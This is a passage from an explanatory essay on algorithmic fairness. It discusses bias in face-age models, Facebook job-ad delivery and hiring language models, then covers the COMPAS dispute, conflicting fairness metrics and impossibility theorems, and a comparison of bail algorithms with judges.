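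Bell and Sagun then trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs of faces, with the same number of faces and the same mix of ages for every racial group. The network was least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled Black. In all but one comparison with another group, the gap was larger than predicted from training on each group separately. The exception must have been the comparison with faces labelled white, since every gap involving those was smaller than predicted. Training the groups together seems to have reduced accuracy on faces labelled Black relative to other minorities, but not relative to faces labelled white.

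This is good evidence that balancing a dataset is not enough, but a factor of 1.19 means that training the groups together accounts for only about a sixth of the final gap. The rest already exists when each group has its own network. That part doesn't come purely from the data either, because Bell and Sagun found that tasks one network handled well could be hard for another.

The gaps nevertheless shrank when extra photographs brought the number of Black-labelled faces to about 1.6 times that of any other group. A company may be able to reduce a disparity by changing its data even if unbalanced data did not cause it.

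### What a cutoff adds

In the earlier example of applicants with strong and weak records, a threshold widened the gap between groups even though the predictions were sound. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) shows how to calculate how much of a disparity comes from the recorded outcome and how much from the threshold.

In a simple example, a company's managers have hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants, and the company trains a program on those decisions. The program's only input is each applicant's sex, so its most accurate score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. To match the managers' decisions as often as possible, it accepts every applicant who scores at least 0.5. It therefore hires all the men and none of the women, which widens the gap in hiring rates from 2 percentage points to 100.

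Plecko and Bareinboim define a person's margin complement as the final decision, 1 for yes or 0 for no, minus the score. It is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. The gap in decisions is then the gap in scores plus the gap in margin complements:

1.00 = (0.51 − 0.49) + (0.49 − (−0.49)) = 0.02 + 0.98

Two points of the program's disparity come from the managers, and the threshold adds the other 98. This is an extreme case of bias amplification, in which a system's decisions show a larger disparity than the outcomes it learned from. A threshold can also shrink a disparity, which is called bias amelioration.

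The threshold widens the gap by 98 points but barely improves how well the program matches the managers' decisions. With the threshold, it matches them 51% of the time. If it instead drew lots, giving each woman a 49% chance and each man a 51% chance, it would match them 50.02% of the time and the gap would stay at 2 points. The managers made similar numbers of offers to men and women, perhaps for many reasons, while the program applied one tiny difference to everyone. The example shows how a machine can worsen a disparity by being more consistent than the people it replaces. Most real models have many inputs, so their scores vary much more within each group and a threshold will rarely have such a drastic effect.

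The full method also separates the causal paths by which a trait such as sex affects the result. Plecko and Bareinboim extend their example by recording which applicants have a doctorate. In a version with made-up numbers, 50% of women and 70% of men have one. Managers used to hire 60% of women with a doctorate and 10% of those without, compared with 70% and 20% of men. A program that accepts applicants with scores of at least 0.5 will hire everyone with a doctorate and nobody else.

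| | Managers' decisions | Program's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 35% | 50% |
| Men hired | 55% | 70% |
| Gap among people with the same qualifications | 10 points | 0 points |
| Gap due to men having more doctorates | 10 points | 20 points |

Unlike the managers, the program does not favour men over equally qualified women, but it doubles the effect of having a doctorate, so the total gap is 20 points in both cases. Someone who looked only at the totals might therefore conclude that the program had copied the managers. The difference could matter in court, because the managers' preference for men looks like disparate treatment, while the program's rule raises the disparate impact question of whether the job really requires a doctorate.

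The method can't show whether the inherited part of the disparity is fair. It compares the program's decisions with the recorded outcomes, which in this example are the decisions of managers who favoured men. If the label is faulty, as it was in the hospital software, the disparity it causes will appear to come from the world.

Separating the world's share of a disparity from the system's share requires a correct diagram of what causes what, with no important common causes left out. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) explains that data alone generally cannot show which diagram is right. In its example, a person's country of origin affects both their religion and their chance of getting a visa. Records from a system that also considers religion could look identical to records from one that does not. Researchers therefore have to use experiments and expert knowledge,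 and state their assumptions clearly, since the separation is only as reliable as those assumptions.

### Who sees a job advertisement

In online advertising, a disparity can also come from other advertisers using the same system. For *Algorithmic Bias*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for careers in science and technology, and asked Facebook to show it to both men and women. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women.

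Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of the time, compared with 0.131%), so a lack of interest among women was an unlikely reason for the gap. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men, so a shortage of women on the site did not explain it either. Lambrecht and Tucker then checked whether the gap was larger in countries where fewer women worked or went to school, which might suggest that the system had learned local prejudices. They found no such relationship, though the World Bank had no figures for many of the countries.

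Researchers who studied a science careers advertisement on Facebook concluded that more men than women saw it because women cost more to reach. Facebook auctions each advertising space, and other companies bid more for women, especially younger ones, possibly because women make many household purchases. A system that tries to get the most views for the money will then show a careers advertisement to more men. According to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, a click cost about 12 cents for either sex, with women a fraction of a cent more expensive.

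If this is right, the disparity had little to do with prejudice in the training data or in the advertisement. Publishing Facebook's code might not have revealed the disparity, because readers would have seen only a program that kept costs down. The obvious remedy was to run separate campaigns for men and women and pay more for the women's. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, Facebook rejected it because US law forbids aiming a job advertisement at only one sex.

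In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation by running the same advertisement for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it at the smallest budgets and less than 45% at the largest. This supports Lambrecht and Tucker, since a small budget wins fewer auctions for users who are expensive to reach.

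But Ali and colleagues found much larger differences when they kept the budget constant and changed the advertisement. The audience for a bodybuilding advertisement was over 75% male, and the audience for a cosmetics one was over 90% female. Most of this difference came from the picture. To test whether users' reactions were responsible, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw a blank white square. When they aimed these at all US users, the audience was about 60% male for the masculine pictures and 45% male for the feminine ones. Users could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software must have analysed the image files and predicted who would be interested.

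Job advertisements showed the same pattern. All had the same target audience and budget, but those for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white. In the most extreme cases, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. Ali and colleagues caution that these figures describe only their own advertisements.

Their results also weaken one of Lambrecht and Tucker's arguments. Women clicked on the careers advertisement more often than men, but Facebook's software may still have predicted that women would click less, because it chose an audience before it had data on many reactions. Comparing countries would not reveal this error if it occurred everywhere. So prices probably explain part of the gap in who saw the advertisement, but the picture may have contributed too.

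Neither study could examine the data from which Facebook's software learned to predict people's interests. Those predictions presumably came from users' past behaviour, so the system may have been reflecting society. But the advertisers had asked to reach everyone, and the system treated a preference some men had shown for one kind of content as a reason not to show women a job advertisement. In a legal settlement reached around the time of Ali and colleagues' study, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from choosing an audience by age or sex for jobs, housing and credit. That restriction would not have prevented any of these results, because Facebook's system produced them without such instructions.

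### Biased programmers or biased data

Another popular explanation is that programmers, who are mostly men and include few Black or Latino people, put their own prejudices into their code. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) compared this explanation with biased data in a randomised experiment. The researchers had about 400 machine-learning engineers build programs that predicted people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of details found on a job application. Most were students on a university course who had some work experience, and the rest were freelancers.

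One group of engineers received training data that represented the population. The others received data with realistic gaps in its coverage of the population, and some also received technical advice or a reminder about bias. Each engineer's program then made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also tested whether changing only a person's recorded sex changed the prediction, much as other experimenters send out identical résumés under different names.

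Cowgill and colleagues found that most of the bias in the predictions came from the training data. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people who scored low on a psychological test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased programs. But engineers of the same sex, particularly men, tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

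About a third of the benefit of better data came from changes in the engineers' behaviour, even though the experiment was designed to separate the effects of people from those of data. Engineers with good data spent more hours on the task and responded more to financial incentives.

This is strong evidence against the idea that programmers' personal prejudices are the main cause, at least for a task like this one. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about those groups. It is also much weaker evidence that design does not matter, because the researchers chose the label, an objective test score. No engineer could decide to predict managers' ratings instead, and none had to set a hiring threshold. The manufacturer of the hospital software made its mistake in the kind of choice that this experiment held constant, by predicting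 cost instead of illness. That mistake didn't require prejudice either, since predicting cost was normal in the industry and had a plausible business reason.

### Language models before and after post-training

The idea that AI mirrors its data is harder to defend for language models, because post-training changes them after they have learned from existing text. Most of the models that Bone and colleagues tested became less favourable to older job candidates during post-training. The original text may have contained prejudice against older people, but it was the same before and after, so something in post-training must have caused the change, even if the developers did not intend it.

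A defender of the reflection view could point out that post-training uses data too, such as example answers and people's ratings of the model's responses. But the developer commissions or selects this data and can change it, so it is not simply a record of how society has behaved. If "data" includes everything a model learns from, tracing a disparity to the data does not show that the cause was outside the developer's control.

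The same models generally favor Black and female candidates. This is a different problem for the mirror comparison, since it runs against the prejudices found among employers. The preference might come from other writing in the training text, such as arguments against discrimination, or from developers' efforts to prevent discrimination. Researchers cannot tell which from the comparison of candidates alone.

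The models may still reflect something in their training material, but this is a much weaker claim than that they reflect how employers have treated people, since almost any result would be consistent with it. An employer also can't use it to predict which candidates a model will disadvantage. A company that expects its software to repeat historical discrimination might look only for bias against Black and female applicants, and miss bias against older applicants or white men. It would have to test for each of these biases in the version of the model it plans to use, since the base model could give different results.

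## What fairness metrics measure and why they conflict

A company testing software for bias must first decide what to measure, and two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same software. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. The score depends on a questionnaire covering topics such as past arrests, employment, housing, drug use and crime among friends and family, but not on race. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records to see who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives results for 7,214 defendants and counts any score of 5 or more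 as "higher risk."

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, relied instead on the fact that the label was about equally reliable for both groups, so a judge had no reason to read it differently for a Black defendant. Flores and colleagues found that the individual scores were also well calibrated by race. Northpointe called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring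 rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica accepted this in its reply but said it was "not the whole story."

The two sides were answering different questions. A judge wants to know how many people with a given score will reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the chance of being labeled higher-risk anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

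*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its dataset, which included too large a share of reoffenders. Correcting it lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes how reliable the higher-risk label looks. It hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### The measures in words and formulas

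In the formulas below, Y is 1 if a person has the outcome and 0 if not, S is the person's score, F is 1 if the system flags the person, and G is the person's group. The vertical bar means "among people for whom."

- Demographic parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group: P(F = 1 | G = A) = P(F = 1 | G = B).
- Error-rate balance requires equal false positive rates, P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = B), and equal false negative rates, P(F = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, G = B).
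- Calibration within groups requires each score to match how often the outcome occurs in each group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s.
- Predictive parity, the standard Northpointe used, requires the flag to be equally reliable: P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = B).

(COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so only the first equality in the calibration formula applies to them.)

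Suppose a court has two groups of 1,000 defendants. Half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend. The court's tool gives each defendant a score of 0.6 or 0.1, and the court flags everyone who scores 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored 0.6 | 800, of whom 480 reoffend | 200, of whom 120 reoffend |
| People scored 0.1 | 200, of whom 20 reoffend | 800, of whom 80 reoffend |
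| Share flagged | 80% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 320 of 500, or 64% | 80 of 800, or 10% |
| False negative rate | 20 of 500, or 4% | 80 of 200, or 40% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated because, in both groups, 60% of the people scored 0.6 and 10% of those scored 0.1 reoffend. The flag also satisfies predictive parity. But someone in group A who will not reoffend is more than six times as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who will not. The example also violates demographic parity, though few people would demand that here. Because group A reoffends at a higher rate, even a tool that predicted every case correctly would flag a larger share of group A.

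### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found the equation that connects these numbers:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, FPR and FNR are its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The equation follows from counting. True positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying the two gives false positives as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate. The rate is 1 × 2/3 × 0.96 = 0.64 for group A and 0.25 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.10 for group B.

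The first term is four times as large for group A as for group B. If the flag is equally reliable in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, group A's false positive rate must be four times group B's. Moving the threshold would not remove the conflict. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance when only scores above 7 counted as high risk, which is the cutoff some critics said ProPublica should have used.

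Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. In place of error-rate balance, they required the average score to be equal across groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not. No score can meet both conditions and be calibrated within groups unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

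A few lines of algebra show why the metrics conflict. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. If m₁ is the average score of people with the outcome and m₀ is the average score of people without it, then p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, which rearranges to p × (1 − m₁ + m₀) = m₀. If two groups have the same m₁ and m₀ but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only if m₀ is 0 and m₁ is 1. Everyone with the outcome must then score 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction.

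Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to scores from software.

Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ, no calibrated score can satisfy demographic parity, which requires the score to have the same distribution in both groups. A score can then satisfy both demographic parity and error-rate balance only if it carries no information about the outcome.

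A court can still choose which measure to satisfy. Suppose the court in the example wants equal error rates and, within that constraint, the most informative flags possible. It would have to flag about 82% of the people in group A who scored 0.6. In group B, it would have to flag everyone who scored 0.6 and 47% of those who scored 0.1, chosen at random. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 53% and a false negative rate of 21%. But 60% of the flagged people in group A would reoffend, compared with 27% in group B, and the court would have flagged 379 people in group B whose scores indicated low risk.

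Leaving error rates unequal can also harm one group more than another. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high-risk label brings a longer penalty. If the label added a year, the false positive rates ProPublica reported would mean that, among defendants who would not be rearrested, Black defendants would serve on average about 2.6 months more than white defendants. If the label brought help instead, as Mayson proposes, the same gap would benefit Black defendants. So the importance of an error rate depends on what happens to the people the tool flags.

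Green and Hu object to calling the theorem an impossibility of fairness, which they say is "mistaking the map for the territory" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They are right that the proof shows only that certain statistics conflict. The conflict is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires each of those statistics to be equal across groups.

### How much unfairness has to go somewhere

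The impossibility theorem shows that something must give, but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact total. Their result covers yes-or-no outcomes and any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is not calibrated within each group:

weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × (group A's share of people with the outcome − group A's share of people without it)

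Miscalibration is the difference between the groups in how often people with the same score have the outcome. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. The weights are larger where there are more people and where both groups are well represented. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

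The court example gives the following figures:

1. The mean squared error is 0.24 for people scored 0.6 and 0.09 for people scored 0.1. Half the defendants have each score, so the overall figure is 0.165.
2. Group A contains 500 of the 700 people who reoffend (71.4%) and 500 of the 1,300 who do not (38.5%). The difference is 0.330, and multiplying it by 0.165 gives a total of about 0.054.
3. People who reoffend have an average score of 0.58 in group A and 0.40 in group B. The gap of 0.18 has a weight of 0.0714, so it contributes 0.0129.
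4. People who do not reoffend average 0.42 in group A and 0.15 in group B. This gap of 0.27 has a weight of 0.1538 and contributes 0.0415.
5. The two contributions add up to 0.0544, the same total as in step 2. Miscalibration contributes nothing, because the score is calibrated in both groups.

The second factor on the right depends only on who reoffends, so the score's designer cannot change it. The total is therefore proportional to the mean squared error, and a more accurate score must have a smaller total. This is because an inaccurate score does not distinguish people well, so it gives those who will not reoffend much the same score as similar-looking people who will. In group A, more of the similar-looking people reoffend, which raises the scores of members who will not.

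Suppose the court improves its tool so that the scores are 0.8 and 0.05. To remain calibrated, the tool must give the higher score to 600 people in group A and 200 in group B. The mean squared error falls to 0.0925 and the total to about 0.031. Group A's false positive rate drops from 64% to 24%, and group B's false negative rate from 40% to 20%.

However, an individual gap can grow even when the total shrinks. With calibrated scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the total would fall slightly further, to about 0.030, but the gap in average scores between the two groups' reoffenders would grow from 0.18 to 0.27. The total is also a net figure, so an imbalance against one group among reoffenders can cancel out an imbalance against the other group among people who do not reoffend.

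Elzayn and Goldin tested standard methods for making models fairer on the COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and because they made the predictions less accurate, they also raised total unfairness. This is a good reason to look for better information before adjusting a score. But accuracy here is measured against the recorded outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that a variable can improve predictions of arrests while making predictions of crime worse. Under the identity, adding such a variable would be an improvement.

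The conflict is also weaker when the outcome is a quantity rather than a yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin imagine outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model whose only input is whether each person's outcome is in the upper or lower half. It predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, but within each half the two groups have the same spread of outcomes. People with the same score then have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome have the same score. The model passes both kinds of test, although its predictions are imperfect and the groups' average outcomes are far apart.

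### Why a longer checklist is not enough

Smola and Smola's main theorem is that no finite list of fairness tests can certify that a model is fair, even if a company keeps adding tests. If the groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every test on the list may fail one that is not on it.

A lender might check that two groups have the same average credit score. If half of the first group scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8, while everyone in the second scores 0.5, both averages are 0.5. A lender that approves people who score above 0.7 would then approve half of the first group and nobody in the second. Comparing approval rates at that cutoff would reveal the difference, but two other groups could pass both tests and still have different approval rates at a cutoff of 0.6.

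The proof represents the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each test measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and the model passes if that distance is zero. If a model passes every test on a list, the arrow is at right angles to all the directions tested. The arrow still has length, so a test in its own direction would detect a difference. This holds even when the groups have equal base rates, so the result is broader than the impossibility theorem.

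The theorem's practical importance is less clear. Smola and Smola also prove that the largest difference that could remain undetected in a model shrinks with each well-chosen test. In the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after only two tests. The theorem also treats every statistical difference between groups as unfairness. Two groups might differ in some obscure combination of questionnaire answers, but showing that this difference wronged anyone would take a further argument.

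### Whether unfairness originates in the data

Smola and Smola conclude, "Unfairness thus originates in the data, not in the algorithm," which bears directly on the reflection view. They reason that if two groups had identical data, any algorithm that did not use group membership would pass every test.

That is true, but it shows only that a disparity requires a difference in the data, not that the data determine how large the disparity will be. In the court example, the gap in flags for the same people with the same scores can be 60 percentage points, about 8 points if the court equalises error rates, or zero if it flags nobody. Equally accurate models can also produce different disparities from the same records.

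The condition that the algorithm does not use group membership also rules out the most obvious kind of discrimination. Software that took ten points off every woman's score would treat women worse than men with identical records. Some real systems come close to this. When Bone and colleagues changed only a job candidate's graduation date, language models excluded the candidate more often if the date implied an older person.

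The proof also takes the outcome to be predicted, Y, as given. For the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, spending and illness would be two different choices of Y, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the company should have chosen.

Smola and Smola describe the difference between the groups as a budget that a designer must decide how to spend, so they do not excuse designers. They suggest that a criminal court might put balanced error rates first, while an employer might prioritize selecting from each group at the same rate. Their remark is therefore best read as a claim about where statistical differences start, and is much weaker as a claim about who or what is responsible for the disparity in a finished system.

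### Whether fairness requires any of these measures

If fairness did not require equal error rates, a court could use a calibrated score without facing a dilemma. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that fairness does not require them, using an example about coins. Everyone gets a random coin and goes to one of two rooms at random. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads whenever it is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

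| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

Hedden thinks the algorithm is obviously fair because it makes the best possible predictions and doesn't use information about which room people are in. Yet it violates error-rate balance, predictive parity and demographic parity, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even and harder to predict. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria and rules out all but calibration within groups as requirements for fairness.

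Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, for example if they suggest that an algorithm relies on a proxy for race. He also doubts that calibration is enough to make an algorithm fair. He thinks a fair prediction can still contribute to an unfair result, in which case it may be better to change the decision or the surrounding society than the algorithm.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden, written with three colleagues, which argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Defendants do differ from coins in an important way. Nobody in the coin game has a complaint about how their coin was going to land, but a defendant who would not have committed a crime can object to losing their freedom because similar people would have.

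The disagreement is partly about which people count as alike. According to the encyclopedia, the principle that fairness means treating like cases alike can support either side of the COMPAS dispute, depending on whether people count as alike when they have the same score or when they will behave the same way. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a more precise principle, that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or sex. If only a future crime could justify detention, everyone who will not commit one should face the same chance of detention, which means equal false positive rates. If high risk is enough to justify it, people at equal risk should get equal treatment, and Hedden's algorithm satisfies the principle.

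Other defenders of error rates see them as a sign of how much a decision-maker cares about each group. Babic and Johnson King look at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the court example, there are 16 false positives for every false negative in group A, compared with one in group B. This difference could suggest that the court cared far less about wrongly flagging people in group A, but the court used the same threshold for everyone, so Babic and Johnson King treat the ratio only as initial evidence of unfairness. Lazar and Stone think a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Their standard seems more useful in practice because it depends on whether anyone could have done better.

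Calibrating a score by race does not ensure that it means the same thing for everyone who receives it, which is the benefit supporters of calibration usually claim. COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated by race, but 47.5% of women with high scores were rearrested, compared with 61.2% of men. ProPublica noted that Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, gives the example of Emily, an invented 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. Calibration by race and age does not establish which of these figures is Emily's own risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has no agreed solution. Hu adds that if someone could identify the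 right group for each person, they could look up the person's risk directly and would no longer need calibration to interpret the score.

A supporter of calibration could make the weaker claim that it is fair to groups on average, but Hu thinks this would be little comfort to someone whose own score is misleading. Checking more groups would improve the predictions but wouldn't settle which group is the right one for that person. Other group measures have the same problem when people use them to show that an individual was treated fairly.

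Hu shows that calibration doesn't guarantee fair treatment for each person. Calibration can still help find mistakes, as Hu allows. For example, the figures for women in Broward County gave officials a good reason to interpret women's scores differently.

### How the choice depends on the records

All of these measures compare predictions with recorded outcomes. For COMPAS, the recorded outcome is a new arrest, so both ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's calibration depend on how closely arrests reflect crime. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) shows that people who make different assumptions about the records should prefer different measures, even if they agree about what is unfair.

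They start from the premise that a gap in decisions is justified only if it is no larger than the real difference between the groups, and they call a larger gap disparity amplification. Under one of Friedler and colleagues' two assumptions, the groups are truly equal, so no gap is justified and the right test is demographic parity. Under the other, the records are accurate, and the right test is error-rate balance. When both groups have the same error rates, the gap in flags equals the gap in base rates multiplied by 1 − FNR − FPR, so it can never be larger than the gap in base rates. In the court example, equal error rates would produce a gap of about 8 percentage points, compared with a real difference of 30.

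Predictive parity sets no such limit. The court's original rule satisfied it but produced a gap of 60 points, twice the difference in reoffending. Yeom and Tschantz prove that the gap can get arbitrarily close to 100 points. A model that flagged almost everyone in group A and almost nobody in group B would satisfy predictive parity if the two groups had equal reoffending rates among the people it flagged, and equal rates among the people it didn't.

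Neither extreme assumption is likely to be exactly true, so Yeom and Tschantz add a number, α, for the share of the recorded gap that is real. The gap in decisions should then be no more than α times the gap in the records. If half of the 30-point difference in the court's records came from heavier policing of group A, α would be 0.5 and the limit would be 15 points. The right value probably varies by offence. Mayson's evidence on marijuana arrests suggests it would be low for marijuana possession.

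Usually nobody can measure α from the records, and knowing it would not settle every dispute. Hedden could accept that the court's records were accurate and still deny that a 60-point gap was unfair, because the court applied the same threshold to well-calibrated scores. Passing the test also proves little by itself, since a model could flag half of each of two equal groups but choose exactly the right people in one and exactly the wrong people in the other.

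Yeom and Tschantz therefore treat a failed test as a reason to investigate. They decline to offer a method that automatically removes disparity amplification because, they say, this "would be treating the symptom rather than the cause." The cause might be a fault in the learning algorithm, inputs that reveal too little about people, or a record that does not match what the court wants to know, and each would need a different fix.

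## Whether automated decisions discriminate more than human ones

A model that fails a fairness test may still treat people more equally than the staff it would replace. As Mayson argues, judges predict who will reoffend with or without software, so refusing to use a model doesn't remove the risk of discrimination. A court or bank considering a model needs to know how the model's disparities compare with those in the decisions people make now.

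### The comparative argument

Proving that a person has discriminated is often hard, because people may hide their reasons or not know them. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that discrimination by an algorithm should be easier to prove. Nobody can tell what a complicated program will do by reading its code, but investigators can run it. They can change one detail of an application, such as the applicant's sex, and see whether the score changes. They can also examine the data the developers used and the outcome they chose to predict.

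Investigators can use those records to check whether a disparity comes from the label, the inputs or earlier inequality, such as worse schooling. If a human manager had made the decisions, investigators would first have to guess what the manager was looking for.

Kleinberg and colleagues, like Mayson, think a program that uses race can sometimes be fairer to Black people than one that ignores it. For example, an admissions program could learn that Black students do better at university than their teachers' recommendation letters suggest, and raise its predictions for them. However, US discrimination law is generally meant to prevent decision-makers from considering race.

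Finding discrimination in automated decisions depends on companies keeping their training data and letting investigators test the software. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The record-keeping they propose would apply only to automated systems, so in practice they partly agree that AI is a separate risk. They also trace biased algorithms to the choices of the people who build them, which seems to count against this view.

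### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues support their argument with an earlier simulation of bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide which defendants to release before trial. By detaining the riskiest defendants first, an algorithm could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. African Americans and Hispanics, who made up nine in ten people in jail, would have benefited most.

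That figure does not show whether the algorithm would treat equally risky people alike. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, tested the city's judges in this way. They defined risk as the chance that a defendant, once free, would miss a court date or get arrested again, which they call misconduct. (Like other measures based on arrests, this one depends partly on policing.)

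A court never learns what detained defendants would have done if released. Arnold and colleagues estimated this using New York's practice of assigning judges to shifts by rotation. Each judge sees a roughly random selection of defendants, but some judges release more of them than others. Suppose that among judges who release 60% of Black defendants, 30% of those released commit misconduct, and that among judges who release 80%, the rate is 36%. If the trend continues, the rate for a judge who released all Black defendants would be 42%. With such an estimate for each race, researchers can work out how often judges release white and Black defendants of equal risk.

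In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) applied a similar method to a simulated algorithm that did not use race. They set it to release the same share of defendants as the judges did. The data covered nearly 600,000 cases from 2008 to 2013.

| | Judges | Simulated algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 73% | 73% |
| White release rate minus Black release rate | 6.8 points | 10.4 points |
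| Gap between defendants of equal risk | 4.2 points | 7.9 points |

By this measure, the algorithm would have been worse than the judges. But most of the racial gap in its release decisions came from defendants who would have committed misconduct. The estimates imply that it would have released about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. The gap was much smaller among defendants who would not have committed misconduct. The algorithm's main fault was therefore that it would have wrongly released a larger share of risky white defendants than of risky Black defendants, which is unfair but perhaps less serious than jailing harmless Black defendants.

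An algorithm can detain far fewer Black defendants than judges do and still widen the racial gap in detention rates. Suppose judges detain 300 of 1,000 Black defendants and 230 of 1,000 white defendants, while an algorithm detains 190 and 117. The algorithm detains 42% fewer people overall, including 110 fewer Black defendants. But the gap in detention rates grows from 7 to 7.3 percentage points, and Black defendants go from 1.3 to 1.6 times as likely as white defendants to be detained. Most Black defendants would probably prefer the algorithm, even though its detention rates are less equal.

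Developers may also be able to correct the algorithm. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) found that a conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of equally risky white defendants. The gap came from the model's inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a past felony conviction than white defendants of equal risk. If they had half a conviction more on average, developers would subtract half a conviction from each Black defendant's record before training the model.

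Doing this for every input removed the gap in scores. It also reduced the model's mean squared error by 12.1%, because the researchers had corrected for the detained defendants whose behaviour nobody observed. It is unclear whether such a model is legal, because it uses race explicitly and a court might call that disparate treatment.

But comparing a corrected algorithm with uncorrected judges would be unfair. In the study of judges, Arnold and colleagues also simulated race-specific release quotas. Quotas for the most discriminatory judges reduced the average gap at equal risk by 36%, and quotas for all judges almost eliminated it. Changing a formula would probably be easier than enforcing a quota on judges. However, the results for the corrected algorithm and the quotas both come from simulations, and none of these algorithms decided a real case.

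### Lending by people and by software

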